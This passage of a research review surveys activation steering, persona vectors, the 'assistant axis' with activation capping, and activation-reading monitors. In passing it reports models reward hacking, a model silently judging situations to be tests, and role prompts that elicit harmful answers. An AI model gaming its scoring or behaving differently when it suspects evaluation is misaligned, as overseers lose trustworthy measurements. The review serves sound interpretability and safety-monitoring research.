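By this measure, subtracting 4 after training works as well as adding 4 during training. But the subtraction applies to every input, including exam questions that don't involve the trait, and it can give later layers activations unlike those they received in training. After preventative steering, the model runs without any edit, which probably explains why it keeps more of its general knowledge.

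The same reasoning suggests two ways the method could fail. The method only removes the need for the weights to learn what lies along the chosen direction, so the model may still learn the trait if the data also convey it through another direction, which the two clusters of sycophancy make plausible. The model may also fail to learn something useful in the data if it lies along the chosen direction.

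MMLU is also a narrow measure of harm. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that earlier checks of the method measured only capability. They applied it to sycophancy and hallucination in three models and added three safety benchmarks. Preventative steering changed which requests the models refused, and the size of the change depended on the trait. They conclude that nobody has yet shown that the method leaves safety unchanged, and that each use needs several safety tests.

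### Traits that barely move

Zeng and colleagues extended the method from the seven traits Chen and colleagues studied to 53, in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The traits covered general style and personality, as well as behaviour as a therapist, a primary school teacher, or an agent that carries out tasks. A language model rated how strongly the answers showed each trait, from 0 to 100.

They sorted the traits by two numbers, the rating without steering and the average gain at the greatest steering strength. A trait counted as natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it. It counted as steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. The rest, which they call intractable, either started below 70 and gained less than 10 points or gave no usable vector.

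| Group of traits | Natural in Qwen | Average gain in Qwen | Natural in gpt-oss | Average gain in gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General style (19) | 3 | 21.4 | 7 | 11.3 |
| Therapist (17) | 6 | 18.4 | 6 | 11.6 |
| Teacher (8) | 6 | 8.1 | 7 | 3.7 |
| Agent (9) | 9 | 3.8 | 9 | 2.4 |

Steering affected exaggerated or undesirable styles most. Hyperbole showed the largest effect in both models, and the top five included hallucination in Qwen and sycophancy in gpt-oss. Steering had little effect on traits such as patience or resourcefulness. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked 7 of the 17 therapist traits as desirable, including all six that were natural in both models.

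Zeng and colleagues conclude that persona vectors are more informative for studying how training has shaped a model than for controlling it. Part of their evidence is a product of the scale they used. A trait that starts at 90 can gain at most 10 points, so natural traits have little room to increase however well the vector works. The study did not systematically test whether steering in the negative direction could weaken these traits, nor did it compare the vectors with random ones of the same length.

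The labels depend little on the vectors. A shortcut based mainly on the unsteered rating gave the same label as the full test for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss. (The ordinary method could not produce a gpt-oss vector for the 53rd trait, "evil", because the model refused to write the examples.) Much of what the study calls a map of a model's character can therefore be produced by asking the model questions and rating its answers. The vectors add information about which weak traits are easy to amplify.

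Some results matter for using such vectors as controls. The best layer was most often layer 20 in Qwen and layer 15 in gpt-oss, so a setting from one model cannot simply be copied to another. Vectors can also interfere with each other. In 40 of the 171 pairs that Zeng and colleagues tested in Qwen, adding both vectors at full strength left both traits more than 20 points below the levels they had reached separately. Both traits were steerable in all 40 pairs.

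### Drift in longer conversations

A chatbot can also leave its usual character without any one trait standing out. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that measures how far a model has moved from its role as a helpful assistant. They had three larger models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each play 275 characters, from a consultant to a ghost. In each character, the model answered 240 questions under five instructions. The **assistant axis** is the model's average activation for its ordinary answers minus its average activation for the characters it fully played.

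The axis is also close to the main direction along which the characters differ. In the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the characters' top principal component was above 0.71 in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lie near the assistant's end, and bards, ghosts and hermits lie near the other end.

To see how models move along the axis, the researchers had another language model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant's end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern held for all three models and with each of the three language models that played the user.

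The drift seems to depend more on what the user says than on how long the conversation is. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the position of the next answer. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model in its role, while emotional disclosures and pressure to describe its own inner experience moved it away from that role.

A further experiment tested whether the projection predicts harmful answers. The researchers had Qwen play one of the characters and answer a harmless question, then asked it for help with something harmful. The correlation between the projection in the first answer and the rate of harmful second answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the projection accounted for 15–27% of the variation. First answers near the assistant's end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. When the first answer was far from that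 end, the outcome depended on the character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A low projection is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that something is wrong.

Lu and colleagues also used the axis for an edit they call activation capping. With u as the axis scaled to length 1 and τ as a threshold, it is

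v′ = v − min(v · u − τ, 0)u

If u is (1, 0) and τ is 3, the activation (1, 2) becomes (3, 2), while (5, 2) is unchanged. This is affine editing applied only when the projection onto u is below τ. The researchers set τ near the average projection for ordinary answers and applied the edit in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a harmful role, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65–89% of the time across the three models, so between a quarter and just over a third of the answers are still harmful with it. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold by their results on these same tests, so the trade-off probably looks a little better than it would on new ones. Capping still compares well with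 subtracting a trait's vector from every activation. A likely reason is that the condition in the formula leaves activations unchanged if they are already in the normal range.

### Monitors that read activations

Developers have become more interested in reading activations because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards safety work with results expected within 6 to 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

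Some newer monitors are probes for one kind of behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, says the probes are efficient enough to run in real time on large numbers of conversations.

Probes and persona vectors can detect only what someone has chosen to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that avoids this limit by turning activations into text. The method trains one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

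Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model classified a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. However, the training rewards descriptions for being useful to the second copy, not directly for being true, so a fluent description could still be wrong. The researchers therefore confirmed their findings with other methods.

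The UK government's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December, describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. The next day, Lindsey wrote that it had become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

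## Why the direction that predicts a concept may not control it

AxBench's linear probes were among the best at detecting a concept but the worst at steering, and Anthropic's "gender bias awareness" feature made Claude 3 Sonnet more biased when researchers turned it up. Several studies from 2026 compare prediction and control directly and trace part of the gap to how people compute directions. An edit can also change a behaviour exactly as intended along a direction that the model does not normally use, so a successful edit does not prove that the model normally uses that direction.

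### The best predictor favours quiet coordinates

The best linear predictor of a two-valued concept, given in the first section, is w ∝ Σ⁻¹d, where d is the mean difference and Σ describes the scatter within the groups. If the coordinates vary independently, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each coordinate of d by that coordinate's variance within the groups. A coordinate with low variance can therefore get a large weight even if the rest of the model doesn't use it.

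Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the difference between the two groups' means is (2, 2), and the variances within each group are 4 and 0.25. Dividing each difference by its variance gives (2/4, 2/0.25) = (0.5, 8), or (0.06, 1.00) after scaling to length 1. The predictor relies almost entirely on the second coordinate, where the groups overlap least. Now suppose the model's output equals the first coordinate. A step of length 1 changes the output by 0.06 along the predictor and by 0.71 along the mean difference, which is (0.71, 0.71) after scaling.

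The ideal steering direction in this example is (1, 0), which changes the output by 1. It predicts the concept poorly: a threshold halfway between the groups would classify only 69% of activations correctly, assuming normal distributions. If the output depended on the second coordinate instead, the predictive direction would also be the better one for steering. Neither formula takes the output into account, so neither can guarantee control.

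There is still reason to expect steering along the mean difference to work better than steering along the predictor. Sadeghi and Becker use the fact that multiplying the predictor by the covariance matrix of all the activations gives a multiple of the mean difference. With two groups of equal size, the matrix in the example has rows (5, 1) and (1, 1.25), and multiplying it by (0.5, 8) gives (10.5, 10.5). So when the predictor's score rises in real data, both coordinates tend to rise equally, although the score depends almost entirely on the second. Steering along the mean difference imitates this change. A step along the predictor raises the second coordinate and barely changes the first, a combination that the later layers may rarely have received as input.

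### Between the predictor and the mean difference

To see where prediction and steering each work best, Sadeghi and Becker built a series of directions between the two. They added a constant λ to every variance before dividing:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹d

Here I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, the differences between the variances matter less, and the direction approaches the mean difference. The researchers express λ in multiples of the average variance τ, which is 2.125 in the example above.

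| λ | Direction in the example | Activations classified correctly | Change in output per unit step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (best predictor) | (0.06, 1.00) | 98% | 0.06 |
| τ | (0.36, 0.93) | 93% | 0.36 |
| 10τ | (0.65, 0.76) | 85% | 0.65 |
| Very large (mean difference) | (0.71, 0.71) | 83% | 0.71 |

In a real model, researchers have to estimate thousands of variances from a limited number of examples. Some λ then helps prediction too, because it stops the predictor from relying on coordinates whose variance looks low only by chance.

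Sadeghi and Becker tested 13 values of λ and the mean difference in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They used TruthfulQA answers to study truthfulness and Yelp reviews to study sentiment. In all six combinations of model and concept, prediction was best near λ = τ, where a random text with the concept scored above a random text without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference. When every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, steering was strongest with λ between 10τ and 316τ. The best direction for steering was also closer to the mean difference than the best direction for prediction was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

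How well the best predictor of a concept steers the model depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best predictor shifted the model towards the true answer only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two had a 27–56% stronger effect. This gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third when the texts used for prediction and steering matched. For a third concept, whether the model can answer a question, the best predictor steered almost as well as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma but not in Llama.

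Predictors also transferred better between models. The researchers fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's on ordinary text and used it to translate directions. Translated predictors kept 81–91% of the margin by which the second model's own predictors beat guessing. Translated mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect, and lost more than the predictors in 11 of 12 cases. Measuring the margin over guessing favours the predictors, because their scores were close to the maximum. On a scale without that ceiling, they did better in 9 of the 12 cases.

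### Directions that the later layers respond to

Gradients can show which directions affect a model's output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, use them to split the effect of a small step v into three factors:

change in the concept's probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

The matrix J turns a small change in the activation into changes in the logits of all tokens. The list r has a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The standard deviation σ and the correlation cover the whole vocabulary and weight each token by its current probability.

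- **Capacity**, σ(Jv), measures how strongly the step changes the model's predictions in any way at all.
- **Responsiveness**, σ(r), depends on how likely the concept's tokens already are. If their total probability is q, it equals √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is 50% but only 0.1 when q is 1%.
- **Alignment**, the correlation, is positive if the step favours the concept's tokens and negative if it favours others.

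Shafran and Geva measured these factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Capacity was highly concentrated. For a typical activation, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the activation's dimensions. Mean differences had 90% more capacity than random directions, and linear probes had 38% more.

They then steered with mean differences on 16,000 web texts and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity alone reduced the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness alone by 95%. When alignment was low, steering made the concept less likely. The direction that best promoted a concept varied widely between texts. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two texts had an average cosine below 0.2. If this is right, one fixed vector cannot suit every input, which may help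 explain why Tan and colleagues found that steering moved some inputs the wrong way.

Low responsiveness may also explain a result from Sadeghi and Becker, who steered three models towards "I don't know" on questions about obscure facts. Steering made a model decline 18–44 percentage points more often when it gave different wrong answers to the same question on repeated attempts, but only 2–5 points more often when it kept repeating the same wrong answer. The edit worked least on the confident errors, where admitting ignorance would be most useful. Steering also rarely produced correct answers, even to questions that the model sometimes answered correctly.

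To make probes better at steering, Shafran and Geva trained a probe for each concept using only the 128 directions with the highest average capacity for that concept. In the two-coordinate example, such a restriction would limit the predictor to the first coordinate and cut its accuracy from 98% to 69%. The real probes' typical accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Their median steering score rose by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. However, the restricted probes often steered only about as well as the mean difference, so the restriction mainly corrected a weakness of probes. For steering alone, the mean difference gives a similar result without computing the gradients.

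### When instructions conflict

There are alternatives to the best predictor other than the mean difference. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied what models do when the system prompt and the user give incompatible instructions, such as when one asks for plain text and the other for JSON, a structured data format. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of these conflicts. A predictor computed as Σ⁻¹d from its activations at the last token of the prompt correctly predicted which instruction it would follow 97% of the time, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the kind of conflict and how the instructions were phrased.

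The researchers then steered the model at layer 12 on four of the conflicts. Without steering, 13.2% of the usable answers followed the system prompt. The Σ⁻¹d direction separated the two outcomes best at this layer, but adding it raised the share to only 15.6%. The most successful direction, an average of four probes each trained on a different one of the conflicts, raised the share to 53.0%.

The steering test did not include the plain mean difference, and the direction that steered best was an average of probes. The averaging seems to have helped. At a steering strength where the average reached 39.5%, the single probes reached only 11–26%. Each probe probably contains features specific to its own conflict, such as JSON formatting, and averaging partly cancels them. The average still had no effect in two of the eight test conditions, and the experiment covered only one model.

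Balp-Straffon and colleagues counted only usable answers because broken text can pass a simple check. With one probe trained on all the conflicts, 27.6% of the answers seemed to follow the system prompt, but 98.3% of the answers were repetition loops.

### Alignment with the output layer

The logit lens offers a simpler test than gradients. It applies the model's final scoring matrix to an activation from an earlier layer to see which token the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measured how often this early prediction is correct and used that rate to forecast whether steering with a mean difference would work.

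The final scoring step is roughly linear, so adding a vector d to the activation adds roughly the scores that the scoring matrix assigns to d itself. If d scores highly for the intended token, steering with d should make that token more likely. This argument ignores how the layers between the edit and the scoring step change d, so it should hold best near the end of the model.

Billa compared 24 pairs of categories, each with matched prompts and one-token answers. The highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. Some of this correlation comes from concepts where both numbers are near zero. Without them, it was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and 0.84 to 0.93 in three others. The strong correlation also depended on matching the prompts, since it was only 0.18 across five looser groups of tasks.

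In Gemma 2 2B, a trained probe distinguished the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. A vector meant to replace London with Paris did nothing at the middle layer, where logit-lens accuracy was zero, but at layer 22 of 26 it made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

Gender was an exception. Logit-lens accuracy reached 50%, and the vector correctly favoured "she", but steering raised the word's probability by only about one percentage point. Billa attributes this to "she" already having a probability of about 40%, which left little room for an increase. This is unconvincing because a probability of 40% can still rise substantially, and by Shafran and Geva's formula a concept is close to its most responsive there. Low capacity seems a more likely cause, although Billa did not measure it.

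The diagnostic may not suit broad behaviours either, since no single token represents sycophancy or corrigibility. The vectors for such behaviours in Llama 2 worked best before the middle of the model, whereas Billa's factual concepts responded only in late layers.

### A failure and a success

A mean difference can also predict a concept without controlling the behaviour linked to it. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the realization effect, a pattern in how people gamble. People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper, which they might still recover, and less after a realized loss, once the money has changed hands.

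The researchers computed a direction from layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B by taking the mean difference in activations between prompts about realized outcomes and matched prompts about paper outcomes, using 756 pairs. On 756 new pairs, the realized version had the higher projection 91% of the time, and 81% of the time on the prompts that asked for a bet. They then added the direction at five strengths, four positive and one negative, and asked the model for a bet and a risk level.

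The median change was zero for both answers at every strength. The average bet rose slightly whether the vector pointed towards realized or paper outcomes, but if the vector controlled the bet, reversing it should have reversed the effect. Natural variation along the direction didn't predict the answers either, since pairs whose projections differed more did not differ more in their bets.

Walsh and Barkett suggest that the direction represents the meaning of the prompt but has little connection to the choice of a number. There may also have been no link between realized losses and caution for the direction to control. Across the 25 models they tested without steering, realized losses led to larger bets, the opposite of the human pattern. Without such a link, there is no reason to expect a model to become cautious when an edit makes a loss look realized. The experiment covered only one layer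 and one token position, and at each steering strength about a quarter of the prompts gave no valid pair of answers to compare.

Steering output language is a much clearer success. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, computed the principal components of activations for parallel sentences in two languages and kept the component that best separated the languages. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5 2B, adding this direction made 99.4% of the characters in the model's answers Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. Steering in the opposite direction reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 0.1%, while a random vector left it at 87%. Language steering worked in seven models from four families, with about 1 to 27 billion parameters.

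These figures come from well-chosen settings. Across all the layers and strengths tested in the 2-billion-parameter model, only 29% of attempts to switch from English to Chinese gave mostly Chinese text without heavy repetition. For Chinese to English, the success rate was 52%.

Removing the direction had much less effect than adding it. Removing it in early and middle layers left Chinese answers almost entirely Chinese, and the Chinese share fell to 18% only when it was removed at the last layer. The direction can therefore switch the language, but the model does not depend on it alone.

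Srivastav also measured how the switch affected accuracy on 200 school science questions. Moderate steering made the model reason in Chinese on 98% of them, compared with 70.5% for an instruction in the prompt. Accuracy fell from 92% to 80.5%, mostly because the model sometimes failed to give its answer in the required format. With strong steering, the model gave no valid answers.

This direction also outperformed the mean difference. With edits of equal size, it switched English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.2% for contrastive activation addition. The mean difference therefore does not always work better, although it did in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. The concepts probably explain more of the difference between the two cases. A change of language affects almost every word a model writes, so it must affect many later computations, whereas the status of a loss affects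 a bet only if the model has learned to connect the two.

### Different vectors with similar effects

Different directions can have the same effect on the output, so a successful edit doesn't establish that its direction is the model's representation of the concept. In the two-coordinate example, where the output equals the first coordinate, adding (1, 5) or (1, −5) raises the output by 1, although the vectors point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.92. We can't tell from the output alone which of them, if either, resembles what the model does by itself.

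Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, state the general result that infinitely many vectors can steer a model in the same way. For small steps, adding a vector v to the activations changes the logits by Jv, where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to those activations. If adding a nonzero vector u has no effect on the logits, so that Ju = 0, then J(v + u) = Jv, and v + u steers the model as v does. The same holds for any multiple of u.

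They tested the idea with five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the trait's rating by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. For sentiment in Llama, the mean difference and the first principal component had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet their ratings differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

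The experiments show less than the proof might suggest. Outputs can get similar ratings without being identical. For formality in Qwen, the random addition moved the logits almost as far (41 units) as the steering vector had (44). Two vectors would also get similar ratings if neither affected the trait much. The proof treats the ignored directions as the same for every prompt, but Shafran and Geva found that they change with the context.

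Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the directions in which activations hardly vary, and from this they estimate that 86–94% of the dimensions are irrelevant to the output. They acknowledge that they have not shown these to be the same as the directions that have no effect on the later layers. Changing activations along a direction where they normally hardly vary can still strongly affect the model's output.

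### Patching along a direction that the model does not use

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how such a direction can mislead researchers who swap activations between inputs, the technique Nguyen and Tan used for their race subspace. Its smallest example is a network that copies a number x. The network computes three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

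The third value carries the number to the output. The first is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect. The second is dormant, because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Now take the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected value and the dormant one, and copy the component along it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

1. The hidden values are (5, 0, 5) in the first run and (1, 0, 1) in the second.
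2. Their projections on the direction are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so they differ by 4/√2.
3. Adding this difference along the direction changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The edit makes the network behave as if the input were 5, although the value that normally carries the number is still 1. The information came from the disconnected value and reached the output through the dormant one.

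Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They used unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John hands milk to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". The model uses the order of the two names to find the right one. They trained two directions to transfer this order between sentences, one in an MLP layer (a component that processes each token separately) and one in the residual stream.

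The table shows how much each swap reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one in the model's predictions. At 100%, both names are equally likely on average, and above 100% the wrong name is more likely.

| What the researchers swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later steps read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

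In the MLP layer, removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output eliminates most of the effect, and swapping the whole activation does not weaken the preference at all. That layer evidently does not normally pass on the order of the names. At least three-quarters of the dimensions in its hidden activation have no effect on its output, which leaves plenty of room for directions that combine a part that cannot influence the output with one that can. The residual-stream direction passes both checks, so the technique can also find directions that the model uses.

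Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that have no effect on later steps, and that edits exploiting this reveal a fact about the network's geometry. They also note that the MLP direction switched GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer this kind of objection in their own paper, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so one that removes nearly half of the preference matters even if it rarely switches the answer by itself.

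The reply's main counterexample is the third value in the copying network, which carries the number. Wu and colleagues remove the part of its direction that does not affect the output, leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

This result depends on leaving the remaining vector short. Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length makes the output 5 again. The remaining part of the misleading direction points the same way, so rescaling it also gives 5. The network has only one output, so only one direction affects that output, and the test can't separate the two cases in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here, because a rotation of the hidden values can exchange the roles of the two directions.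 The GPT-2 results don't have this problem, and the failure of the whole-activation swap is strong evidence that doesn't require splitting a direction into parts.

### Edits at random places

Researchers also use successful edits to argue that a concept sits in a particular part of a model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) warned that a successful edit there doesn't show that the part was necessary, or even the best one to edit. A common method for changing a stored fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, edits one MLP layer, and it works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues give a possible mechanism, showing that this edit is roughly equivalent to a change along one direction and has almost no effect without that direction's disconnected part.

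Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the inference on truthfulness. They repeated the set-up of inference-time intervention on Alpaca-7B, choosing the 16 of the 1,024 attention heads whose probes best distinguished true from false answers. Applying the usual mean-difference edit to these heads made the model's answers more truthful and informative than applying it to random sets of 16. This looks like good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

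But the comparison favours the chosen heads. Where a probe does badly, the mean difference is probably noisy too, so the edit may fail because its direction is poor rather than because the head doesn't matter. To compare heads more fairly, Wang and Veitch trained the edit itself to make true answers more likely than false ones. The trained edit worked about as well at the 16 chosen heads as fine-tuning all the heads, but it often worked just as well at random sets of 16.

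When 24 randomly picked heads were then tried one at a time, five matched full fine-tuning, and none of those five had an accurate probe. The deliberately chosen heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which test how a model ranks given answers rather than what it writes.

"Single head" somewhat overstates how local these edits were. Training restricted where an edit could write, but its strength at each token depended on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. The edit could therefore read information about truthfulness from one head and act through another. The result also comes from only one model and one concept. Still, edits at unrelated heads succeeded too, so a successful edit is not evidence that the right heads were chosen. This helps a developer who only wants more truthful answers, because a trained edit can work in many places. But the developer can't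 infer where the fault came from by looking at where the edit works.
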